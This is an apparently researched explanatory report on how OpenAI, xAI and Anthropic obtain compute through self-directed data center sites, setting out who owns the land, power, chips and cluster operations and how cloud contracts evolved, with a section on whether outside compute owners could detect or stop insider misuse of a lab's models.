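# Frontier AI labs' move toward data centers they direct themselves: Stargate, Colossus and Anthropic's dedicated sites

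## The parts of an AI data center and who can control each

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses tens of thousands of specialized chips for training and running artificial intelligence models. Since 2024, three American frontier labs, companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, have added sites they direct themselves, while also renting capacity from large cloud companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a group of sites called Stargate. xAI, which makes the Grok models, built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk has since made xAI part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is arranging dedicated sites with several partners. The labs want these sites for compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run their models.

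Hyperscalers and neoclouds supply most of it. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Fluidstack, are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips or build sites for them.

Calling one of the new sites a lab's "own data center" is usually imprecise, because different companies can own the land, buildings and computers, and the phrase doesn't specify which of these the lab owns. At Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, Lancium owns the land, Crusoe builds on it, Oracle rents the buildings and OpenAI uses the computers, according to DCD's *Building OpenAI’s Stargate* (2025), a trade press feature. "Self-directed site" is a safer term for a data center whose design, capacity or use one lab directs, whoever owns it.

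### Six layers

The bottom layer is land. Before the AI boom, a data center might have filled 100,000 to 300,000 square feet of a single city building. Fortune (2026) described new campuses going up in the Texas Hill Country or the Arizona desert because their chips need so much power, water and land. Electricity is the hardest of these to find, so developers look for "powered land", sites with a realistic supply of it. Walter-Warner (2025) reported that two investment firms, Silver Lake and Commonwealth Asset Management, had launched a $400 million venture to assemble such sites. A landowner chooses who may build and keeps whatever rights the ground lease reserves, but owning the land doesn't let them see what the computers are doing.

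The powered shell is the data center building on the land, with electricity and cooling but no computers. According to Miller Thomson, a Canadian law firm, the landlord typically delivers the finished building, secured power capacity, room and routes for cooling equipment, and floors strong enough for very heavy racks. The tenant brings the racks, cabling, security and computers. Rent usually depends on the electrical capacity the landlord commits rather than the floor area, and first lease terms run five to ten years.

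How much the landlord can do after handing over the building depends on the lease. Some leases have the landlord run and maintain the building, while others pass nearly all of that work to the tenant. Morgan Lewis, an American law firm, says tenants often prefer the second kind when they want to keep the landlord out once the shell is built. Macquarie (2026) announced a platform, owned by the Australian firm's funds and Singapore's GIC, that would "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic. The announcement did not specify whether "operate" meant only looking after chillers and generators or also administering the computers, a different job that carries very different powers.

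Electricity is a separate layer because the right to it does not automatically come with the land. That right usually arises from contracts and tariffs, and a buyer of the site generally needs the utility's consent to take it over, according to the property brokerage Kidder Mathews. Either the landlord or the tenant may be the utility's customer. Some sites also generate their own power. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, found that at least three of Stargate's seven US campuses will burn natural gas on site to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Whoever cuts the supply stops everything on the site once the backup generators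 run out of fuel, but cannot choose to stop a single job.

The fourth layer is the accelerators, chips made for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. They sit in servers, which technicians stack by the dozen in racks and wire together into a cluster. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that servers and networking make up about two thirds of a site's capital cost. The party that pays for them is often neither the landlord nor the lab. In its database of 96 sites, Epoch AI uses "owner" for whoever owns the chips, who need not own or run the building, and lists users separately. It has identified an owner for 86 sites and a user for 71. The chip owner decides who gets the machines when a contract ends. During the contract, the owner's power depends on the terms and on who runs the machines.

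The fifth layer is cluster operation, or running the machines. The cluster operator installs the basic software, assigns machines to users, watches the network and replaces what breaks. Its administrative access lets it suspend an account or take machines away from one customer while the rest of the site keeps running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the billing and technical records cloud companies already keep would probably let them tell a large training run from other work and count the compute it used. The operator would not see finer details, such as the kind of training data, without access to the customer's code and data.

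The top layer is the workload, the job that runs on the machines. Most of it is either training, in which a model learns from data, or inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Controlling the workload means choosing which model runs, for whom and on what task. The lab nearly always has this control, even where it owns nothing in the layers below. For example, Anthropic has built its own software to distribute jobs among different chips at different cloud companies, according to the prospectus for its stock offering, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

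### Four arrangements

Labs combine these layers in four main ways. In ordinary cloud rental, the provider owns and runs the chips and sells access to them over the network to many customers at once. In a second arrangement, which is close to the one at Abilene, the provider does the same work at a dedicated site, but one lab is the sole or main customer and the site is designed around its needs.

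Under the third arrangement, a lab signs long leases for both the chips and the building. Anthropic has begun to do this under the name Anthropic Direct. Its partners secure the real estate, power and facilities and manage the data centers, Forlini reported, while Anthropic leases the compute from them. A lab can direct a lot of capacity this way while owning very little. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to Global Data Center Hub.

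A lab that fully owns its data center controls every layer, though it still buys chips from a manufacturer and usually some of its power from a utility. xAI went furthest toward full ownership when Musk dropped talks about renting at Abilene and built in Memphis instead.

| Layer | Ordinary cloud rental | Dedicated site run by a provider | Leased chips in a leased building | Full ownership by the lab |
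|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Provider or its landlord | Provider or a developer | Developer or investors | Lab |
| Powered shell | Provider or its landlord | Provider or a developer | Developer or investors | Lab |
| Electricity | Provider or its landlord, usually from a utility | Provider or developer, from a utility or on-site plant | Landlord or lab, from a utility or on-site plant | Lab, from a utility or its own plant |
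| Accelerators | Provider | Provider | Leasing partner | Lab |
| Cluster operation | Provider | Provider | Lab, partner or contractor, depending on the contract | Lab |
| Workload | Lab, alongside other customers | Lab, as sole or main customer | Lab | Lab |

Real sites don't always fit neatly into the grid. Public documents are least often clear about who operates the cluster under a lease, because "managing the data center" can mean either of the two jobs described above. One campus can also belong in two columns. The SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the company training its own Grok 5 at Colossus II while selling Anthropic capacity across both Colossus sites. Colossus II therefore belongs under full ownership for SpaceX's work on Grok, and under cloud customer for Anthropic.

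### Megawatts, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Builders measure a data center by the electricity it can draw. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares 100 megawatts to the demand of roughly 75,000 homes. Epoch AI says a gigawatt would supply a mid-sized city such as San Diego.

A data center's capacity can mean either its IT power or its total facility power. IT power covers the servers, storage and network equipment. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses, and is 20 to 50 percent higher. Announcements use both figures. For example, the developer Vantage lists its Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, at 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility.

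Power alone does not fix how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. For that, analysts use the H100-equivalent, a unit of compute equal to the output of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about two quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,018,696 H100-equivalents. Dividing one by the other gives

1,018,696 ÷ 824 ≈ 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt,

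or about 1.2 million per gigawatt of IT power. That rate holds for the chips at Abilene and not for later ones. Epoch projects 4.2 million H100-equivalents for Shackelford County in 2028, which works out at 3 million per gigawatt. All of these are estimates of what a site could do at full stretch, and average power use typically runs at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

### Why an outside owner might restrain insiders

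Who controls the computers also affects whether anyone outside a frontier lab could stop an insider from misusing its best model. An insider here is someone with authority or privileged access in the lab, such as an executive or a senior engineer. That person might turn the model to private ends, perhaps using a version that nobody outside the company knew about. Running a handful of copies would take few chips, but running thousands around the clock, or secretly training a stronger model, would take a great many. Another company that owned those chips might notice the use and refuse it, but no outsider would be in that position if the lab owned and ran them itself.

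The idea draws on work on regulation by Heim and colleagues, who proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments, much as banks do in the policing of money laundering. Chips suit this purpose because an outsider can detect them, count them and deny access to them. Providers would secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules by restricting access. The scheme would also cover companies that supply their own compute, so that a lab could not escape it by labeling its use internal. The proposal targets the lab as a whole rather than a rogue group within it, but the mechanism is the same.

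An outside owner can restrain an insider only if the owner can see the insider's use, can stop it, and is willing to stop it.

An outsider may know a site's capacity, or how heavily a customer is using it, without knowing what the workloads are. A 2025 case shows how much a cloud provider can learn from usage records. After the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft investigated without opening the customer's files, its president wrote in a message to employees (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). It reviewed its own business records, found evidence of the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and concluded that the evidence supported parts of the report. Smith also acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of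 its privacy commitments.

Stopping a customer's computing requires both the technical means and the right to use them. Microsoft had both, and disabled particular subscriptions of the unit while continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel. Either side may end the agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic on 90 days' notice, which is a long time if the aim is to interrupt something already under way. Musk wrote that SpaceX also "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

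Under the scheme Heim and colleagues propose, much of a provider's motive to act would come from a legal obligation. Without one, the owner weighs its own interests, which can favor either interfering or leaving the customer alone. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month at the full rate, which gives SpaceX a strong reason not to interfere. But a supplier that is also a rival has reasons to do so. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may put their own need for compute first. When Roytburg asked about Musk's claimed right to take the machines back, Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management said the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision".

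## How exclusive cloud contracts gave way to dedicated sites

In 2023 OpenAI trained all of its models on machines that Microsoft supplied. The two companies loosened that arrangement in stages between 2024 and 2026, and OpenAI can now get computing from any provider. xAI gave up on a large rental from Oracle and built its own data centers. Anthropic had long used several cloud providers, and in 2026 it began leasing dedicated sites.

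### OpenAI and Microsoft

The exclusive arrangement dates from July 22, 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its only cloud provider. OpenAI needed a lot of capital for computing power. OpenAI (2019) explained that selling a product would have raised money but changed the company's focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI (2023) announced a much larger investment from Microsoft on January 23, 2023, and said Azure would remain the sole cloud "for all OpenAI workloads across our research, API and products". An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

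That sentence covered limits on both where OpenAI got its computing and which cloud could sell access to its models. The companies relaxed the two limits at different times, and only the limit on computing determines who runs the machines that OpenAI's researchers use.

On June 11, 2024, Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to extend Microsoft's Azure AI platform onto Oracle's cloud "to provide additional capacity for OpenAI" (Oracle, 2024). This probably left Microsoft's exclusivity formally intact, since OpenAI was still using Azure, even though it ran on Oracle's equipment. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then clarified that it was still training its frontier models in Microsoft's cloud.

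Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity ended on January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate. Microsoft instead took a right of first refusal, which normally means that OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before going to someone else. Microsoft (2025) did not say how long it had to respond or whether it had to match a competitor's price. It said it had "approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training". OpenAI therefore still needed permission, and the work Microsoft first allowed it to move elsewhere was mainly the development of new models. The API stayed exclusive to Azure under a contract running to 2030, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services. GeekWire interpreted the change as clearing the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others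 on Stargate.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on October 28, 2025, as OpenAI was reorganizing its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. In the same agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. The API would now remain exclusive to Azure until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had described in 2019 as a system that masters more fields than any one person could. OpenAI could offer its other products on any cloud, and could do the same with the API for American national security customers.

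The October agreement also let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods through 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came sooner. OpenAI (2025) said this research included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". An insider misusing an unreleased model would therefore be using something to which an outside company had rights. But those rights did not entitle Microsoft to monitor what OpenAI's staff did with the technology, and Microsoft could hardly assert them over a model it did not know existed.

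The remaining limits were mostly about sales. In a joint statement on February 27, OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) said Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without any memory of earlier ones. They also said their agreements had always allowed for partnerships like OpenAI's new one with Amazon. On April 27, they dropped the Azure restriction in an amendment that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced in matching posts. OpenAI can now serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new products go to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the separate rights to research.

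By then OpenAI already had deals with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). It had also turned down an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the project. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Microsoft will be in two new buildings next to the eight that Crusoe is building for OpenAI and Oracle.

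These changes reduced what any one supplier could learn about OpenAI's computing. When every workload ran on Azure, Microsoft's ordinary business records covered all of OpenAI's cloud use. Now several companies supply the computing, and each has records of only its own share. The public terms don't require them to share this information with each other.

### xAI and Oracle

xAI had no exclusive contract to escape. In early 2024 it was renting about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs from Oracle, which made it one of the largest customers of Oracle's cloud, according to DatacenterDynamics, the trade publication also known as DCD. The two companies were discussing a much bigger deal, a rental worth $10 billion over several years for a planned supercomputer.

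The technology publication The Information reported on July 9, 2024, that xAI and Oracle had ended their talks. Musk wanted the supercomputer sooner than Oracle thought possible, and Oracle worried that xAI's preferred location did not have enough power. But a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the capacity under discussion had gone to another customer, according to *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (Bajwa and Singh, 2024). xAI kept its existing contract to train models in Oracle's cloud.

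Musk confirmed the same day that xAI would build the system itself "for fastest time to completion". He wrote that because xAI's fate depended on being the fastest, "we must have our own hands on the steering wheel". In *Oracle Loses Out to Musk's Impatience*, Peers attributed this remark to a belief in doing things yourself if you want them done right.

The order of events is less clear than these accounts suggest. Memphis officials had presented the project the month before, and Morris (2024) covered it on June 18 in *Elon Musk selects Memphis for ‘world’s largest’ supercomputer site*. Musk may have chosen Memphis because the talks were failing, or let them fail because he already had Memphis. Each side also had a reason to tell the story its own way, since Musk could present the break as boldness and it suited Oracle to have another buyer waiting. Still, speed is the best-supported motive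 for the move. Musk stated it at the time, and The Information's sources independently described a quarrel over the schedule. The build that followed also fits this motive. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk said xAI brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online in Memphis in 122 days.

### Anthropic's suppliers

From 2023 Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google, both of which also invested in it. Because it used both, neither had as much control over its computing as Microsoft had over OpenAI's. Microsoft later became an investor and supplier, and in 2026 Anthropic also began renting computing capacity from SpaceX.

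Anthropic still depends heavily on the three hyperscalers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus commits it to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, or $269.4 billion in all. All three also sell access to Claude through their clouds, for which Anthropic pays them a fee, and offer competing AI models. But the balance among suppliers has shifted. Bishop (2026) found in *Who’s getting Anthropic’s compute spending?* that more of the spending in Anthropic's computing deals goes to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft.

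Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any influence held by the cloud companies that both invest in Anthropic and supply it must therefore come mostly from their contracts and from running the machines.

### Why the labs moved

All three labs were short of computing capacity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that Oracle's machines would "enable OpenAI to continue to scale". Anthropic's prospectus describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive". The shortage appears to have been expensive for the company, which swung from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 after spending about $5 billion on short-term compute, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings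 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The analyst Harrison Rolfes said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that compute and energy are the biggest hurdles the company faces.

Scarcity is a good explanation for adding suppliers but a weaker one for dedicated sites, which need the same scarce chips and electricity as a cloud company's data centers. A long lease on a whole site lets a lab reserve capacity years ahead, so it does not have to outbid other customers for whatever is free that month.

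Anthropic itself gives cost as a reason for the move. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half its revenue, and it expects Anthropic Direct, its program of leased sites, to bring "long-term economic advantages", Forlini reported. Anthropic began signing the purchase commitments and leases only around the end of September, so there are no results yet to check that forecast against. A leaked version of the prospectus also described the outside data center operators as having a limited track record, which could make them less dependable than the hyperscalers, according to Сизов (2026), in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*, a Ukrainian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

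The choice of chips matters mainly to Anthropic, which runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators and treats them as one pool. This keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. But most of that flexibility comes from renting in several clouds, which Anthropic did before it leased a site of its own. Its $161.2 billion of equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom may add to that flexibility, because the hardware doesn't come bundled with a cloud company's services. Chips don't explain xAI's move, since it rented Nvidia's from Oracle and then bought Nvidia's for Memphis.

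OpenAI also wanted to loosen its contract so it could sell to businesses that buy their computing from Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an internal memo in April 2026 that the Microsoft partnership was holding back those sales, according to Index.vn. This helps explain the amendment later that month but has little to do with who builds or runs OpenAI's data centers.

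In its prospectus, Anthropic warns about the risks of buying compute from competitors. It calls its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex." Because these companies also develop AI, they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. They could also "gain insight" into Anthropic's operations and compute needs and use it to compete with Anthropic. Forlini reports that Anthropic is pursuing Anthropic Direct to reduce its dependence on them.

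Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that any supplier has done either. Some evidence supports the worry about capacity. Days before the prospectus became public, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) described the company as struggling to get enough capacity from the three hyperscalers, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. No comparable report shows a cloud company exploiting what it learned from Anthropic's usage.

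In OpenAI's case, the same motive is largely an inference by observers. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* asserted that OpenAI wanted to break away from Microsoft, and O'Brien took the split at Abilene as a sign that the two were drifting apart, but the companies' joint statements describe a strong and continuing partnership. The inference is plausible because the October 2025 agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, making it more openly a competitor, and because OpenAI had depended heavily on Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, examined accounts in which about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft.

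The companies' announcements, Forlini's account of the prospectus and the press reports on the Oracle talks do not mention escaping oversight as a motive. This is weak evidence, because a company with that motive would be unlikely to announce it. The labs' later contracts are stronger evidence against it. OpenAI ordered $250 billion of services from Microsoft in the same agreement that freed it to use other providers. Anthropic has arranged to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029 from SpaceX, a direct rival, and outside partners will manage its Anthropic Direct sites. A lab trying to escape oversight would probably not have made these arrangements. xAI is harder to judge because it did take control of most of the layers, but the dispute over the schedule is enough to explain that.

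Anthropic's concern that suppliers might learn its trade secrets is the closest any of the labs comes to such a motive. But a competitor could learn Anthropic's plans from much the same usage records that a cloud company could use to detect an undisclosed training run. A lab that moves its work elsewhere to protect its secrets therefore also keeps the cloud company from seeing evidence of such runs.

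## OpenAI's Stargate sites, layer by layer

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, with Sam Altman beside him. Stargate was to be a company investing $500 billion in AI data centers. Its leading partners were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and the Emirati investment firm MGX, according to *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* (Jackson, 2025).

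That company has little visible role at the sites. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey of the seven US Stargate campuses listed Oracle or SoftBank as the hardware owner at every one, and other firms were constructing the buildings. But the name came to cover more than the company. In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more sites, which brought planned capacity to about 7 gigawatts, and Route Fifty's *OpenAI’s infrastructure platform to open five new data centers* (2025) already treated Stargate as OpenAI's own building program. By April 2026 OpenAI was using the name for its whole effort to obtain compute. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) defines Stargate as a "long-term effort to build the compute foundation" for advanced AI and adds that the "financing models and partnership structures may evolve", so under this definition a site can belong to Stargate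 whoever owns it.

The same post announced that OpenAI had passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, meaning it had signed for that capacity, most of which did not exist yet. Oracle reported that month that 200 megawatts were operating at Abilene, the only Stargate campus then open, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI counted a little over 9 gigawatts planned across the seven campuses, so OpenAI probably included capacity elsewhere or counted the same sites more generously.

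Even as a loose label, Stargate does not cover all of OpenAI's projects. The company did not use the name when it announced its two biggest projects of summer 2026, in Pike County, Ohio, and Effingham County, Georgia.

### Abilene

Abilene, in west Texas, is the oldest and best-documented campus. Crusoe is putting up eight data center buildings on Lancium's land for Oracle to rent. In 2024 Crusoe formed a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to own the buildings and raise money for them, much of it borrowed.

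Crusoe also arranged the site's electricity supply. Five months before the White House announcement, it applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant on the site and received approval six days later, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, a firm that sells research on such plants. Crusoe then ordered 29 turbines derived from jet engines because the larger turbines that utilities prefer had waiting times of up to seven years. The campus also draws power from the grid, some of it from local wind farms.

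Doing without a full grid connection was supposed to save time, and at first it did. Crusoe began constructing the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced a year later that they were operating. That was faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. But during its first winter the campus went offline for days at a time because of faults in power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. These faults stopped OpenAI's computing there, although they were in layers OpenAI did not control.

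Oracle owns the chips, which Epoch AI identifies as Nvidia's B200 and B300 models. Crusoe has disclosed that each building holds about 50,000 of them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the whole campus at $31.2 billion.

On September 10, 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had handed over six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity, to its customer. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were in place and ready to use. The full figure of 824 megawatts of IT power depends on Epoch's estimate for the last two buildings, which it based on satellite images. In March, Building 8 looked about the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Epoch allowed another seven months for it to open, which gave early November. But elsewhere in the same entry, Epoch dates Building 3's opening to late May, a gap of eight months, which would put Building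 8's opening near the end of November.

With all eight buildings running, Abilene is the third-largest AI data center in Epoch AI's database by power and the second-largest by compute. With only the six that Oracle has confirmed, it would be fifth on both measures, just behind a Microsoft site in Atlanta.

Oracle owns the chips and also operates the cluster. OpenAI stated in April 2026 that the site "operates on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure". Oracle does not appear to run the facility itself, as Epoch AI treats it as the chip owner "rather than the facility operator".

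OpenAI supplies the workloads. *Stargate Community*, an OpenAI page from early 2026, described Abilene as already "training and serving frontier AI systems". In April OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5, then its newest model, at Abilene on Nvidia's GB200 systems. By Epoch AI's timeline, only the first two buildings were in service at that point. They held about 255,000 H100-equivalents on 206 megawatts of IT power, which limits how much computing Abilene could have contributed. OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether every stage of training took place there.

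The GPT-5.5 run bears directly on whether an outsider could restrain an insider, because a company other than OpenAI administered the cluster. At Abilene, OpenAI left Microsoft's cloud for another outside operator, Oracle. Oracle handles only a share of OpenAI's computing, but for that share it has much the same role Microsoft once had.

### The six other campuses

No other Stargate campus had computers running as of its latest Epoch AI record. For Shackelford County and New Mexico, those records are Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, both from July 2026. For the other four campuses, the latest record is the April survey, which gives total facility power instead of IT power. All the capacities below are planned.

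| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Operator | Planned capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas ("Frontier") | Vantage | Oracle | Not named | 1,400 MW of IT power | Under construction, none running (July 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico ("Project Jupiter") | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | Not named | 1,750 MW of IT power | Under construction, none running (July 2026) |
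| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | SB Energy runs the site; cluster operator not named | 1.2 GW in total | First building going up (April 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin ("Lighthouse") | Vantage | Oracle | Not named | 1.3 GW in total | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan ("The Barn") | Related Digital | Oracle | Not named | 1.4 GW in total | Foundation work (April 2026) |
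| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Not named | Under 0.3 GW in total | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

The operator column has the least information. Oracle will probably run the chips it owns, since that is its business and its role at Abilene. The two SoftBank sites have no such precedent. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is "building and operating" the Milam County campus, according to Epoch AI, but that could mean only the buildings and power supply.

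Developers often bring in investors, as Crusoe did, so the developer column doesn't show who will ultimately own each building. Many companies can have a stake in one campus. In Saline Township, OpenAI is sharing the cost of improvements to a local recreation center with Related Digital, Oracle, the builder Walbridge and the investment firm Blackstone.

Most of this capacity is due in 2028. State filings give February 2027 as the completion date for the first building in Shackelford County, and Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment. It expects the tenth and last building in November 2028. Since April, it has lowered its projection for the finished campus from 4.2 million H100-equivalents to 3.6 million. For New Mexico, Epoch AI added a year to the completion date on a stormwater permit because the buildings still had no finished roofs in June.

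Power supply could push these dates back. Cleanview calculates that Stargate's developers are building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation. Vantage ordered more than 670 engines for Shackelford County, and Project Jupiter will depend on fuel cells with a capacity of up to 2.45 gigawatts, thousands of times larger than a typical fuel cell installation. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a pipeline that would have carried gas to those fuel cells. Public authorities can therefore delay a campus for years through decisions about its land and fuel, long before it runs any workload that could be inspected.

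Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told a group of Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview puts the cost of an ordinary powered shell at $9 billion to $11 billion.

### A canceled expansion and more rented capacity

The Abilene expansion that Microsoft took over would have enlarged OpenAI's campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. OpenAI canceled it in March 2026 and chose to direct that capacity to other locations. The change shows that a lab may lose little by leaving a site it does not own. Crusoe kept the project and found another customer.

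At about the same time, OpenAI moved from relying mainly on Stargate to a mix with more ordinary cloud capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. Compute Forecast is a minor outlet, and its distinction between Stargate and Oracle is shaky because Oracle supplies most of the Stargate sites. But the general shift toward cloud providers is consistent with the large Azure commitment and the Amazon and Google deals that OpenAI had already signed.

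The same article traces OpenAI's projected spending on compute through 2030 from about $1.4 trillion down to roughly $600 billion in February 2026, then back up to about $750 billion. With plans moving that much, a lab has good reason to prefer contracts it can reshape over buildings it must fill. The delays at Abilene would have pushed OpenAI the same way. Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, found that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June, three months after their original completion date. (Epoch AI has them running by late May.)

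Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, left in August after 17 months. In October OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at xAI, in charge of its compute and data center units, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*. He replaced Sachin Katti, who stayed on as an adviser.

### The Pike County lease

OpenAI's largest commitment to a single site is in southern Ohio. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 gigawatts of IT power at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County. News reports often give the size as 10 gigawatts, as in the headline of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The figures are compatible if the larger one is total facility power, because the extra 25 percent is well within the usual range for cooling and losses.

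The Pike County project is separate from the Stargate site at Lordstown, although both are in Ohio and backed by SoftBank. Lordstown is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, with a small data center planned alongside. The village has since banned further data centers. The Pike County project is more than 25 times as large as the Lordstown site. It lies on private land and on cleaned-up federal land at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium.

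SB Energy will "build, own, and operate the data center" and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to OpenAI. The US Department of Energy controls part of the land. SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028, largely over existing power lines, and construction will continue through 2032. Most of the capacity still needs new power plants, permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI will start paying only when capacity is ready.

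The announcement is less clear about who will own the chips and who will administer the cluster, the two layers that matter most for oversight. It specifies Nvidia equipment throughout but doesn't name its owner. Nvidia is providing credit support for the "land, power, and shell" for the first 4.25 gigawatts, wording that suggests someone will finance the chips separately. The phrase "operate the data center" is as ambiguous here as in Anthropic's leases. SB Energy's business is energy and buildings, so it may well run the power and cooling while another company administers the cluster.

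If OpenAI does that job itself, it will have more control in Pike County than in Abilene, even though it will own no part of the buildings. If a cloud company does it, OpenAI will be in much the same position as it is with Oracle. Either way, OpenAI is working with Nvidia on the design and testing of the site, including software that manages workloads across the cluster.

In June, while OpenAI was still negotiating the lease, the headline of Hsiao (2026), *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described the deal as "sealing" OpenAI's shift from building to renting. That was premature, because within six weeks OpenAI had announced a campus it intended to develop itself.

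### Project Camellia

Project Camellia is in Effingham County, Georgia, about half an hour's drive from downtown Savannah. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (July 22, 2026) describes it as a data center that OpenAI "is designing and developing". w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice of leasing capacity from a third-party operator. An early state planning filing proposed four buildings totaling 4.4 million square feet, according to Van Brimmer's *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center* (2026). The campus should open in 2028.

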